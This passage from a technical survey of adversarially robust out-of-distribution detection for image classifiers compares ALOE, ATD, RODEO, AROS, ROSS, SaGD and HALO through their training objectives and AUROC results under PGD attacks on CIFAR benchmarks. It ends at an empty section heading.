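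The next step is to choose two test radii, one for inliers and one for outliers, measured at the network's input resolution. They can differ, since an attacker who wants to get a forbidden image past a filter perturbs outliers, while one who wants to disable a system with false alarms perturbs inliers. Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider tests that perturb one side at a time more realistic than the combined attack. The separation condition applies to both kinds of test, because the detector's decision about an image doesn't depend on which side the image came from.

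Checking the radii against the data before training is useful. A nearest-neighbour search in the chosen norm finds auxiliary outliers within $\epsilon_i + \epsilon_o$ of an inlier, and removing them avoids contradictory targets. People can then label a sample of images perturbed to the full radius by an attack on a robust network. The radius $\epsilon_o$ is too large if they often see a known class in a perturbed outlier, and $\epsilon_i$ is too large if they can no longer recognise the class of a perturbed inlier.

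The test radii are a natural starting point for the training radii. If the resulting network is too inaccurate on clean images or cannot withstand both attacks, it is better to reduce the radius that guards against the less harmful error. In the example on the line, with a gap of 3, suppose attackers can move either kind of input by 2. Fully protecting one kind leaves a radius of less than 1 for the other. If a car brakes at false stop signs but only slows down when it rejects a real one, accepting a false sign is the more harmful error, so the outliers should get the radius of 2.

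Adversarial training within the inlier radius $\epsilon_i$ also protects the class labels. Reducing the radius makes it easier to perturb an image of a stop sign so that the classifier labels it a speed limit sign, and the detector might accept the altered image with full confidence. Even if false alarms do little harm, a small $\epsilon_i$ is therefore justified only when wrong labels are also unlikely or do little harm.

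Candidate networks should all be tested at the same radii, whatever radii they were trained with. If each were tested only at its own training radius, as in ALOE's sweep, the network with the smallest radius would usually look best because its test was the easiest. Testing at several radii, up to and somewhat beyond the expected attack radius, also shows whether robustness declines gradually or drops sharply just past the training radius.

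## Retests with larger perturbations and attacks on the detector

ALOE's strong results at its default radius of 1/255 did not hold up in a later test with larger perturbations. In 2022, Azizmalayeri and colleagues retrained ALOE and several other defences at a radius of 8/255 and attacked each one through its detection score. When they perturbed both inliers and outliers, ALOE usually scored outliers higher than inliers.

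### The 2022 re-evaluation

The attack on existing defences used ten PGD steps from a random start. It lowered inlier scores and raised outlier scores. Methods that need auxiliary outliers used Food-101, a collection of photographs of dishes, for training. The AUROC values are averages over eight sets of test outliers, including handwritten digits, scenes, birds and flowers.

One of the existing defences, HAT (helper-based adversarial training), is a variant of standard adversarial training that gives up less accuracy on clean images. It uses no outliers. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also proposed a method of their own, ATD (adversarially trained discriminator). They tried several detection scores, including OpenMax, which recalibrates the logits with a statistical model of each class. The results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were:

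| Method | Score | Clean | Inliers attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | confidence | 73.5% | 46.2% | 44.2% | 17.4% |
| HAT | confidence | 77.0% | 56.0% | 54.8% | 32.5% |
| HAT | OpenMax | 82.1% | 61.3% | 64.8% | 41.5% |
| AOE | confidence | 78.0% | 54.4% | 52.7% | 28.5% |
| ALOE | confidence | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATD | its own | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

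ALOE stayed above chance when the attack perturbed only the inliers or only the outliers, though barely in the second case. When the attack perturbed both, HAT with OpenMax beat ALOE by 12.8 points, even though HAT was trained without outliers. Most of that lead comes from the OpenMax score, since HAT leads by only 3.8 points when both methods use confidence.

HAT also trains its classifier differently, so standard adversarial training and AOE are better comparisons for judging the joint objective. In the combined test, ALOE beat standard adversarial training by 11.3 points but beat AOE, which leaves its outliers clean, by only 0.2. Perturbing the outliers had added 12.9 points in the original experiments at 1/255. Under the outlier attack, where it should help most, it added only 1.1 points here. Training on perturbed pictures of food evidently gave little protection against perturbed outliers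 of other kinds.

This does not mean that joint training cannot work at 8/255, because ATD also trains on perturbed inliers and perturbed Food-101 images. It reached 69.3% even though its attack took 100 steps instead of ten. Its main difference from ALOE is that a separate network, the discriminator $D$, learns only to tell inliers from outliers. The discriminator works on features $f(x)$ from a HAT classifier, and a generator $G$ turns random noise $n$ into artificial outlier features. The discriminator maximises

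$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \min_{\delta} D(f(x+\delta))\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\log\big(1-\max_{\delta} D(f(z+\delta))\big)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{n}\big[\log(1-D(G(n)))\big],$$

where $x$ is an inlier, $z$ is a real outlier, and $D$ is the estimated probability that the features come from an inlier. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.5. The generator trains to fool the discriminator, which should produce outliers close to the boundary.

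The robust features matter most. With features from an ordinary network, ATD's AUROC in the combined test dropped to 2.9%. With HAT features and a discriminator trained without perturbations, the AUROC was 51.1%, so the perturbations added 18 points. ALOE has to learn robust features, classify inliers and reject outliers in a single classifier, which may be one reason for its lower score.

### Limits of the comparison with ALOE's original results

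The larger attack radius explains only part of ALOE's decline. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also attacked the same networks at 4/255, a radius Chen and colleagues had used. Both teams used ten steps of 1/255 at this radius, with confidence as the score, but ALOE's AUROC in the combined test was 75.5% in the original experiments and 37.3% in the retest.

The training outliers are a likely cause of this gap. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from the large, varied Tiny Images collection, while the retest used Food-101, which covers a single subject. ALOE's AUROC on clean images was also much lower in the retest, at 84.3% against 98.3% in the original experiment at 1/255. But the retest also used different test outliers and a network trained at 8/255, so Food-101 may not explain the whole gap.

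Halving the attack radius also changed the order of the methods. The table compares them in the combined test, with confidence as the score.

| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 39.4% | 17.4% |
| HAT | 54.1% | 32.5% |
| AOE | 51.4% | 28.5% |
| ALOE | 37.3% | 28.7% |

At 4/255, ALOE was the worst of the four, 14 points behind AOE. Perturbing the Food-101 images seems to have hurt performance at this radius, although the gap between the two networks could also be due to chance.

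ALOE's average combines very different results on the sets of test outliers. At 8/255, its AUROC in the combined test was about 51% on LSUN and iSUN, two collections of scenes, but between 19% and 23% on each of the other six sets. One of those six, Places365, also consists of scenes, so the subject of the images does not explain the difference. HAT with OpenMax varied less, from 32% to 46%.

Datasets with more classes were even harder. On CIFAR-100, ALOE did best with a score that measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of each class. Its AUROC with this score in the combined test at 8/255 was 26.4%, compared with 25.5% for AOE, 36.3% for HAT and 55.3% for ATD, which again used its own score. When the inliers came from Tiny ImageNet, ALOE with the confidence score had an AUROC of 0.5% at a radius of only 4/255, below the 12.7% for standard adversarial training.

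Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe RATIO's objective as identical to ALOE's apart from the norm, but they did not test RATIO. ALOE's results may not apply to RATIO, because RATIO searches longer for harmful perturbations of outliers and allows them to be larger than those of inliers.

### Why an attack on the label can overstate robustness

Some earlier papers had reported much better robustness because they attacked the classifier instead of the detector. The OSAD paper, for example, measured outlier detection on images perturbed to change the classifier's predicted label. Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on OSAD and on their own ATD, perturbing only the CIFAR-10 inliers at 8/255. The table gives the AUROC under each attack.

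| Method | Clean | Attack on the label | Attack on the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSAD | 82.7% | 81.3% | 54.4% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 91.8% | 83.7% |

Each attack did the most damage to the output it targeted. OSAD's detection score fell by 1.4 points under the label attack and by 28.3 under the detector attack. ATD's classifier labelled 62.2% of the images correctly under the label attack and 84.7% under the detector attack.

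This is because a label attack that moves an image from 95% for "ship" to 95% for "car" may pass through a point where each class has about 50%. A confidence-based detector might reject the image there, but the label attack continues because the loss is still rising. An attack on the detector would instead stay in that uncertain region.

Even an attack on the right target can be too weak. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2022), who developed the certified detector ProoD, found that better adapted attacks broke two published defences. An evaluation therefore has to suit the defence. If a network's gradients are misleading, or if a score is nearly flat around most images, a standard search may fail even though harmful perturbations exist. More steps of the same search may not help, but a different loss, new starting points or a gradient-free attack might.

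Low scores under attack are more conclusive than high ones, because an attack's failure to find a damaging perturbation does not prove that none exists. Certified methods avoid this problem by calculating a bound that covers every allowed perturbation, but in 2022 Azizmalayeri and colleagues judged that these methods could not yet compete with adversarial training at 8/255.

ATD passed some of these checks. AutoAttack lowered its AUROC in the combined test only from 69.3% to 68.8%. Perturbations computed on seven other models and applied to ATD left its AUROC at 86% or higher. If these had lowered it more than direct attacks did, that would have been a sign of misleading gradients.

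### When robustness on the two sides conflicts

Azizmalayeri and colleagues use points in a plane to illustrate a further difficulty. Inliers fill several rectangles, outliers lie nearby on some sides, and a small network learns to separate them. In different runs, they perturbed different groups of points by up to 1 unit during training.

Without perturbations, the boundary separated the clean points well but left little margin. Perturbing the inliers pushed the boundary outward, though less on the right, where there were outliers. Perturbing the outliers pulled it inward on the sides facing them. With both perturbed, the inliers gained a wide margin in directions without outliers. Where the two groups faced each other, the boundary had to be a compromise, because a wider margin for one group left a narrower margin for the other.

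They conclude that robustness on inliers and outliers may conflict, and that the weight of the outlier loss needs to be chosen carefully. But the results on photographs do not show that this conflict limited ALOE. ALOE did better than AOE under both single attacks at 8/255, and ATD did much better than ALOE under both, so robustness could still be improved on both inliers and outliers.

### Later tests of ALOE

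In their RODEO paper, Mirzaei and colleagues tested ALOE on CIFAR-10 with a much longer attack, which used 1,000 PGD steps and ten random restarts to perturb both inliers and outliers within 8/255. ALOE's AUROC was 84.3% on clean images and 27.8% under attack, less than a point below the 2022 result with ten steps. The low score in the first retest was therefore not due to its particular attack settings. However, the new test is not an independent replication, because the two papers share several authors and the matching clean scores suggest that they used the same networks.

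The main table of the RODEO paper lists different figures for ALOE on CIFAR-10, 97.8% clean and 5.0% under attack, but the detailed results in the appendix indicate that these belong to ATOM.

Another experiment in the same paper treated a random 60% of a dataset's classes as inliers and the rest as outliers, and averaged the results over five such splits. On CIFAR-10, ALOE had an AUROC of 52.4% on clean images, which is close to chance, and 25.6% under attack. Adversarial training without outliers had 65.2% and 20.6%, and RODEO had 79.6% and 62.7%.

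*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) introduced AROS, which does not need outlier images. It trains a classifier on perturbed inliers, fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, and samples artificial outliers from the unlikely regions of these Gaussians. A further layer uses the features as the starting state of a system that changes over time, and is trained to encourage inliers and outliers to settle at different stable points. A small perturbation should then fade as the state returns to its stable point.

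They also used a 1,000-step combined attack, so their results with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are comparable with those of Mirzaei and colleagues. The table gives the AUROC at 8/255. In each column, the inliers come from one dataset and the outliers from the other.

| Method | CIFAR-10 inliers, CIFAR-100 outliers | CIFAR-100 inliers, CIFAR-10 outliers |
|---|---|---|
| ALOE | 16.1% | 1.3% |
| ATD | 37.1% | 12.1% |
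| RODEO | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| AROS | 80.1% | 67.0% |

These pairs are particularly difficult because the images look alike and differ only in their classes. AROS performs far better than the other methods, but a layer that dampens perturbations might also weaken the gradients that PGD relies on. Mirzaei and Mathis therefore also attacked AROS with AutoAttack and an adaptive version of it. An independent test would still be valuable, since Mirzaei led the work on both AROS and RODEO.

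### Smoothing the detection score

Adversarial training is not the only way to make a detector more robust. ROSS, the 2026 method of Stoica and colleagues, works with an ordinary network and leaves its weights unchanged. It makes 25 copies of each image, adds random noise to them and calculates a detection score for every copy. It then combines the median score $S_{\text{med}}$ with the median absolute deviation $\sigma_{\text{med}}$, which measures how much the scores vary:

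$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(S_{95}, S_{\text{med}}) + \max(0,\, S_{\text{med}} - S_{95})\Big(1 + \frac{\lambda_s}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\Big).$$

The threshold $S_{95}$ is the value that 95% of held-out inliers exceed, and $\lambda_s$ scales the bonus for stability. With $S_{95} = 0.60$ and $\lambda_s = 0.05$, an image with a median of 0.90 gets a score of 1.20 if its deviation is 0.05, but only about 0.98 if its deviation is 0.20. An image with a median below 0.60 gets no bonus, so stability does not raise the score of an outlier with a low median.

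Stoica and colleagues attacked inliers and outliers separately, with 40 PGD steps. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10 for plain confidence, ROSS applied to confidence, and ROSS applied to fDBD, a score based on the distance to the decision boundaries.

| Score | Inliers, 4/255 | Outliers, 4/255 | Inliers, 8/255 | Outliers, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 48.7% | 25.1% | 27.9% | 3.8% |
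| ROSS with confidence | 69.7% | 70.0% | 52.3% | 52.7% |
| ROSS with fDBD | 74.3% | 74.6% | 59.1% | 58.8% |

The improvement is large for a method that needs no retraining, but the detector is still only slightly better than chance at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, all versions of ROSS stayed below 45% at that radius. More noise gives more protection, up to a point, but makes detection worse on clean images. With one base score, raising the noise level from 0.025 to 0.1 increased the AUROC under the outlier attack at 8/255 from 18.9% to 54.3%, while the clean AUROC fell from 91.2% to 84.7%.

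These figures may be optimistic because the attack targeted the underlying score, not the complete ROSS score. Stoica and colleagues also tried attacking ROSS itself by averaging gradients over five randomly noised copies of each input, with a radius of 4/255. This attack was about 3 points less effective than the standard attack, which they take as support for their evaluation. But the strongest possible attack on ROSS must do at least as much damage as an attack on the underlying score, so their attack on ROSS cannot have found the worst perturbations.

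In the retest at 8/255, ALOE scored 66.4% with inliers attacked and 53.8% with outliers attacked, roughly the same range as ROSS. The two studies used different networks, test outliers and numbers of steps, so we cannot tell from these figures which method is more robust. Stoica and colleagues did not test ALOE or RATIO, and they acknowledge that adversarially trained defences may still be preferable against stronger attacks.

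### Training for a flatter loss surface

In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) tried to improve adversarial training itself. Training on perturbed images can make the loss change abruptly when the weights change slightly. To address this, their method, SaGD, moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most before each update. It calculates the gradient there and applies it to the original weights, which favours regions where the loss is low and flat. SaGD trains on perturbed inliers without any outliers, and scores an image by the distance between its features and those of nearby training images.

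Li and colleagues compared SaGD with ATOM and ATD under five attacks with a radius of 8/255, using six sets of test outliers. The averages in the table also include the clean test.

| Method | CIFAR-10, average AUROC | CIFAR-100, average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 79.1% | 80.1% |
| ATD | 87.4% | 77.4% |
| SaGD | 94.8% | 87.6% |

The attacks come from a toolbox for attacking classifiers, and the results suggest that they targeted the predicted label rather than the detector. A working attack on the detector should lower the AUROC, but on CIFAR-100, PGD raised SaGD's from 87.3% to 88.1%, and another attack left ATD's unchanged from clean images. ATOM's AUROC on CIFAR-10 under PGD was 72.6%, whereas Azizmalayeri and colleagues had measured 15.6% under the inlier attack, 44.7% under the outlier attack and 6.7% under both. The comparison did not include the attacks that defeated ALOE, so SaGD's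 high scores do not show that it would withstand them.

The flatter loss also seems to help only modestly. Without the flattening step, SaGD's average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose from 27.7% to 32.4%, and its AUROC hardly changed. Leaving out the perturbed training images raised the FPR95 by about 46 points, so most of SaGD's advantage in these tests comes from adversarial training.

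## HALO: separate terms for clean performance and stability

In the joint objective, each worst-case loss trains the model both to predict well on the clean image and to keep its prediction stable on nearby images. HALO (helper-based adversarial OOD detection), by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, separates these tasks by replacing each worst-case loss with an ordinary loss on the clean image plus a penalty on how far a perturbation can move the prediction. They took the penalty from TRADES, a method for training robust classifiers, and added a further term from later work on "helper" examples.

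### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided the errors of a classifier under attack into two groups. Some images get the wrong label even when clean. Others get the right label but lie so close to a decision boundary that an allowed perturbation can push them across it. The robust error is the sum of the two shares:

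$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

Reducing clean errors can increase the errors an attack causes, and vice versa. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the correct label switches between two classes at intervals of $\epsilon$, which is also the attack radius. A classifier that follows every switch makes no clean errors, but an attacker can fool it on every input. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

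For a two-class classifier whose label is the sign of $f(x)$, Zhang and colleagues proved the bound

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\, \phi\big(\beta f(x) f(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The left side is the gap between the robust error and the lowest possible clean error. The function $\phi$ is a smooth substitute for counting mistakes, $R_\phi(f)$ is its average on clean inputs, $R^*_\phi$ is the minimum of that average, and $\psi^{-1}$ converts the excess loss into an error rate. The last term is large when a perturbation can change the sign of $f$. It depends only on how well the clean and perturbed outputs agree, not on the correct label.

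With more than two classes, TRADES minimises

$$-\log p_y(x) + \beta \max_{\delta\in B(x,\epsilon)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{k} p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The search for $\delta$ has to start from a small random perturbation, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image.

The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.031 (about 8/255), raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7% and raised its robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6%. With a larger network and $\beta = 1$, TRADES was more accurate than standard adversarial training both on clean images (88.6% vs. 87.3%) and under attack (49.1% vs. 47.0%).

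### Helper examples

Adversarial training can also move the decision boundary further from the data than the attack radius requires. *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off* (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2022) found that the margin grows too much along certain adversarial directions, which reduces accuracy. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the same effect.

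Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's remedy, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds helper examples, some deliberately mislabelled. Let $\delta$ be the perturbation from the TRADES search. The helper example is $\tilde x = x + 2\delta$, at twice the distance from the original image, and its label $\tilde y$ is the class that an ordinary, non-robust network predicts for $x + \delta$. If a ship's perturbation makes the ordinary network predict "car", the robust network is trained to predict "ship" up to the radius and "car" at twice the radius. The boundary should then settle between the two. If the perturbation does not fool the ordinary network, the helper label is still "ship", and the term widens the margin instead.

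### HALO's two losses

HALO uses the full HAT loss on inliers and a similar loss without a helper on outliers:

$$\ell_{\text{in}} = -\log p_y(x) + \beta_1 \max_{\delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big) - \gamma \log p_{\tilde y}(\tilde x)$$

$$\ell_{\text{out}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,\mathcal U\big) + \beta_2 \max_{\delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

The total loss is the average of $\ell_{\text{in}}$ over inliers plus $\eta$ times the average of $\ell_{\text{out}}$ over auxiliary outliers. Here $\eta$ plays the same role as $\lambda$ in the earlier objective, and it multiplies both outlier terms.

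| Term | Weight | Default on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean loss on inliers | 1 | 1 |
| Stability penalty on inliers | $\beta_1$ | 3 |
| Helper loss | $\gamma$ | 0.5 |
| Clean loss on outliers | $\eta$ | 2 |
| Stability penalty on outliers | $\eta\beta_2$ | 6 |

A low penalty limits how much an attack can change the confidence. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of at most $\kappa$ means that no class probability changes by more than $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$. With $\kappa = 0.08$ the limit is 0.20, so an inlier with a clean confidence of 0.90 stays at or above 0.70, and an outlier at 0.15 stays at or below 0.35. As with ALOE, this holds only if the search has found the true maximum.

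HALO's divergence terms are similar to ALOE's losses when clean predictions are close to their targets. If an inlier's clean prediction gives the correct class nearly all the probability, the divergence is approximately $-\log p_y(x+\delta)$, which is ALOE's inlier loss. If an outlier's clean prediction is uniform, the divergence is $H(\mathcal U, p(x+\delta)) - \ln K$, which is ALOE's outlier loss minus a constant. The two methods therefore differ mainly on images whose clean predictions are far from the target. For example, suppose the model gives a blurred ship a probability of 0.60 for ship and 0.40 for car, and no perturbation changes this. HALO's divergence penalty is then zero, so only the clean loss raises the probability of ship. ALOE would keep raising that probability at the worst perturbation.

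As Lyons Keenan and colleagues say, the training search comes to resemble the outlier attack as the network converges. They say the same of the inlier attack, but the comparison shows that for confident inliers the search becomes a label attack instead. HALO therefore keeps ALOE's mismatch between training and the inlier attack.

HALO's clean outlier loss fixes one flaw in ALOE's. ALOE's cross-entropy penalizes a prediction that gives five classes 0.199 each and five classes 0.001 each slightly more than one with a confidence of 0.91. HALO's divergence from uniform is 0.66 for the first prediction and 1.80 for the second, so it sensibly penalizes the more confident prediction more.

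### From the detection error to the objective

The derivation starts by treating the detector as a two-class classifier. Let $H(p(x))$ be the entropy of the prediction and $g(x) = H(p(x)) - \tau$, so that the detector rejects $x$ when $g(x)$ is positive. Let $Y = 1$ for outliers and $-1$ for inliers. The robust detection error then has the same two parts as before: images on the wrong side of the threshold when clean, and images on the right side that a perturbation can carry across. The TRADES argument suggests minimising

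$$\phi\big(g(x)Y\big) + \max_{\delta}\phi\big(\beta g(x)g(x+\delta)\big).$$

Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose $\phi(a) = e^{-a}$. For an outlier, the first term becomes $e^{\tau - H(p(x))}$, which is smallest when the entropy is largest. Minimising the divergence from uniform has the same solution, because $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\mathcal U) = \ln K - H(p)$, and gives the clean outlier loss.

The equivalence holds for a single image but not for an average over many. With the exponential, a small rise in entropy would reduce the loss six times as much for an outlier with entropy 0.5 as for one with entropy 2.3. With the divergence, the reduction is the same for both. The substitution therefore changes which outliers influence training most when the network cannot reach high entropy on all of them.

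HALO departs further from the second term, which penalises perturbations that move the entropy across the threshold. HALO penalises any change in the whole distribution, which Lyons Keenan and colleagues present as a heuristic that works well in practice. If the divergence is zero, the distributions are identical and so have the same entropy, but different distributions can also have the same entropy. A prediction of 91% ship and 1% for each other class has the same entropy as one of 91% car and 1% for each other class, yet the divergence between them is 4.06.

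This extra strictness is useful for inliers, whose labels must also stay the same, but for outliers it makes the network resist changes that would not affect the detector. The search can also miss the most harmful perturbation, because the perturbation that changes the distribution most may not be the one that lowers the entropy most.

HALO omits the detection loss on inliers because cross-entropy with the correct label already lowers the entropy. The final objective thus takes its structure from the TRADES bound, but the bound does not apply to it.

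### The two-dimensional experiment

In the experiment with points in a plane, perturbing one kind of input during training protected only that kind. The experiment used HALO's objective without the helper and with every weight set to 1. The four networks differed only in which stability penalties their training included. Each had two hidden layers of 64 units and trained for 400 epochs.

The inlier and outlier squares each have sides of 3 units, and a perturbation can move a point by up to 1.5 units along each axis. The closest inliers and outliers are 4 units apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so perturbations from both sides leave a gap 1 unit wide for the detection boundary.

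The two inlier classes are exactly 3 units apart, so their perturbation ranges meet. A network's output is continuous, so its confidence must pass through 0.5 between the classes. An attacker can move some inliers into the thin strip where confidence is below the 0.9 that the detector requires. The boundaries of the network with both penalties therefore cannot be strictly perfect, although Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe them that way. The task is easier than real detection in one respect, because the test outliers come from the same regions as the training ones.

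### The CIFAR-10 benchmark

The main benchmark used a ResNet-18 trained for 50 epochs with TIN-597 as the auxiliary outliers and a radius of 8/255. The test attacks used the same radius and 40 PGD steps. All methods without their own detection score used GEN, a generalised entropy that is more sensitive than ordinary entropy to small deviations. The table gives the AUROC averaged over six outlier sets: CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, house numbers, textures, scenes and handwritten digits.

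| Method | Clean | Inliers attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.6% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 96.7% | 9.5% | 64.6% | 0.5% |
| TRADES, no outliers | 72.0% | 57.6% | 60.5% | 46.1% |
| ALOE | 76.5% | 53.1% | 59.0% | 35.9% |
| OSAD | 79.1% | 57.2% | 62.2% | 39.6% |
| ATD | 88.0% | 66.1% | 72.3% | 48.9% |
| HALO | 91.1% | 77.8% | 79.6% | 61.8% |

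HALO had the highest average under every attack. On clean images, its average was the highest among the methods that defend against both single attacks, but more than 5 points below that of outlier exposure. ALOE did worse than TRADES under all three attacks, even though TRADES uses no outliers in training.

The averages hide one clear exception. This table breaks down the combined attack by outlier set.

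| Outliers | ALOE | TRADES | ATD | HALO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 31.9% | 44.5% | 35.0% | 48.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 35.8% | 49.2% | 40.6% | 57.4% |
| House numbers | 35.1% | 51.8% | 37.6% | 61.9% |
| Textures | 35.6% | 48.1% | 46.0% | 70.6% |
| Scenes | 35.9% | 49.2% | 38.8% | 55.0% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 41.4% | 33.6% | 95.5% | 77.1% |

ATD beat HALO by 18 points on handwritten digits but lost by 14 to 25 points on every other dataset. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suspect that ATD's unstable training with a generator overfitted the detector to this simple dataset. ATD did not train on digits, though, so this explanation would only hold if its artificial outliers happened to help it detect them. A second ATD model with different training data also scored 95.9%, which makes a lucky run unlikely. Without the digits, the averages are 58.8% for HALO, 48.6% for TRADES, 39.6%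 for ATD and 34.9% for ALOE.

Under the combined attack, HALO performed just below chance on CIFAR-100, the outlier set most similar to CIFAR-10. Its average FPR95 under that attack was still high at 71%, though lower than ALOE's 88%.

The attack seems to have had enough steps, since going from 40 to 120 lowered HALO's combined AUROC by less than 0.1 points. Perturbations computed on ATD and a gradient-free version of Square Attack both did much less damage to HALO than direct gradient attacks, so there is no sign of misleading gradients. However, the outlier attack can miss the most harmful perturbation because it maximises the cross-entropy with the uniform distribution, as ALOE's training search does. An attack aimed directly at GEN might lower the scores further.

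### How the weights change the results

Lyons Keenan and colleagues varied one weight at a time on CIFAR-10, left the others at their defaults, and averaged three runs per setting.

Raising $\eta$ improved the AUROC on clean images and under all attacks but slightly lowered clean and robust accuracy, as one would expect from giving outliers more weight. The helper weight $\gamma$ had no consistent effect, but 0.5 gave the best AUROC under attack and the best accuracy. The default was changed to 0.2 for CIFAR-100.

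With $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = \beta$, a low $\beta$ gave high accuracy and a high AUROC on clean images but a lower AUROC under the combined attack. Part of the reason is that a network can reduce the stability penalty by making all its predictions more alike, and the penalty would be zero if every image got the same output. A $\beta$ of 6 gave a higher AUROC than 3 under the combined attack but a lower one under either single attack. The HALO paper attributes this to the lower clean AUROC at 6, which means the score starts lower before any attack.

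A separate sweep varied $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ independently. A higher ratio of $\beta_1$ to $\beta_2$ generally helped against the inlier attack, and a lower ratio helped against the outlier attack, but ratios too extreme in either direction reduced performance against both. The HALO paper suggests that an extreme weight disrupts how the model learns accurate labels, which detection also depends on. The table compares the best setting for each attack with the default.

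| $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ | AUROC, inliers attacked | AUROC, outliers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 78.0% | 80.4% |
| 3 | 3 | 77.6% | 80.1% |
| 2 | 5 | 77.6% | 80.7% |

Tuning HALO to a particular attack hardly matters in practice, although Lyons Keenan and colleagues conclude that users can tailor it to the attack they fear more. The two tuned settings differ by 0.4 points under the inlier attack and 0.3 under the outlier attack, about as much as HALO's results vary between runs. Under each attack, the order of the two settings also reversed on one of the six outlier sets.

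These sweeps used the same six outlier sets as the benchmark, and the paper describes no separate outliers for choosing the weights. The default values may therefore work slightly better on the test sets than on new outliers. Since neighbouring settings perform similarly, this advantage is probably small compared with HALO's lead.

### Which parts of HALO produce the gain

The ablation compares versions of the method with weights chosen so that each has a robust accuracy of about 47.5%. All figures are averages over three runs on CIFAR-10.

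| Method | $\beta$ | Accuracy | AUROC, clean | Inliers attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 6 | 80.6% | 71.9% | 57.6% | 60.8% | 46.3% |
| HAT | 3 | 83.6% | 76.3% | 58.2% | 62.6% | 43.7% |
| HALO without helper | 6 | 83.4% | 90.2% | 75.7% | 77.9% | 58.8% |
| HALO | 3 | 84.2% | 92.0% | 77.6% | 80.2% | 60.4% |

Most of the gain over TRADES comes from the outlier terms. Adding them at the same $\beta$ raised AUROC by 12.6 points under the combined attack and by 17 to 18 points on clean images and under the single attacks. The ablation adds the clean outlier loss and the outlier stability penalty together, so it does not show how much each contributes.

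The helper version is better by another 1.6 points under the combined attack and about 2 points in the other tests. It also uses a smaller $\beta$. In the sweep, lowering $\beta$ from 6 to 3 improved results under the single attacks, so the smaller $\beta$ may explain some of the gain there. The same change worsened results under the combined attack, so the helper probably accounts for all of the 1.6-point gain, although results without the helper varied by about 1.2 points between runs.

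Lyons Keenan and colleagues added the helper because earlier work had found that more accurate classifiers tend to be better detectors. The rows without outliers only partly support this. HAT was 3 points more accurate than TRADES and better at detection on clean images, but 2.5 points worse at detection under the combined attack.

They also tried helper examples for outliers, which lowered the combined AUROC to 51.1%. They argue that training outliers differ from test outliers, so a wide margin around the training outliers is useful and shrinking it hurts performance.

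The choice of detection score matters less. Replacing GEN with plain confidence lowered HALO's combined AUROC by 0.8 points and its clean AUROC by 1.3 points. ALOE and TRADES also used GEN in the benchmark, so the score cannot explain HALO's lead over them.

The 26-point gap between HALO and ALOE may partly reflect a difference in outlier weight. Lyons Keenan and colleagues do not report which $\lambda$ they used for ALOE. If they used the original 0.5, ALOE gave outliers a quarter of the relative weight that HALO did. More weight on outliers improved detection in HALO's own sweep, so a larger $\lambda$ might have narrowed the gap. It is less likely to have closed it, because ALOE also trailed TRADES, which gives outliers no weight.

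The inlier loss is a more promising explanation. In the 2022 re-evaluation, HAT, which contains the TRADES penalty, beat standard adversarial training by 15 points under the combined attack at the same radius. Replacing only ALOE's inlier loss might therefore improve it substantially. No one has yet compared ALOE at several values of $\lambda$ with HALO without the helper and with matched weights. Until then, the results support HALO as a whole more firmly than they support the claim that its new outlier loss is better than ALOE's.

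Extra training data also affects HALO's lead over ATD. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used a feature extractor trained on additional inliers from Tiny Images, labelled by an ordinary classifier. Lyons Keenan and colleagues left these images out of their main benchmark for fairness. When they gave both methods the extra images and larger training runs, ATD's average under the combined attack rose from 48.9% to 59.1%, while HALO's was 60.8%. Without the digits, HALO was still 7 points ahead.

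### Results on other inliers

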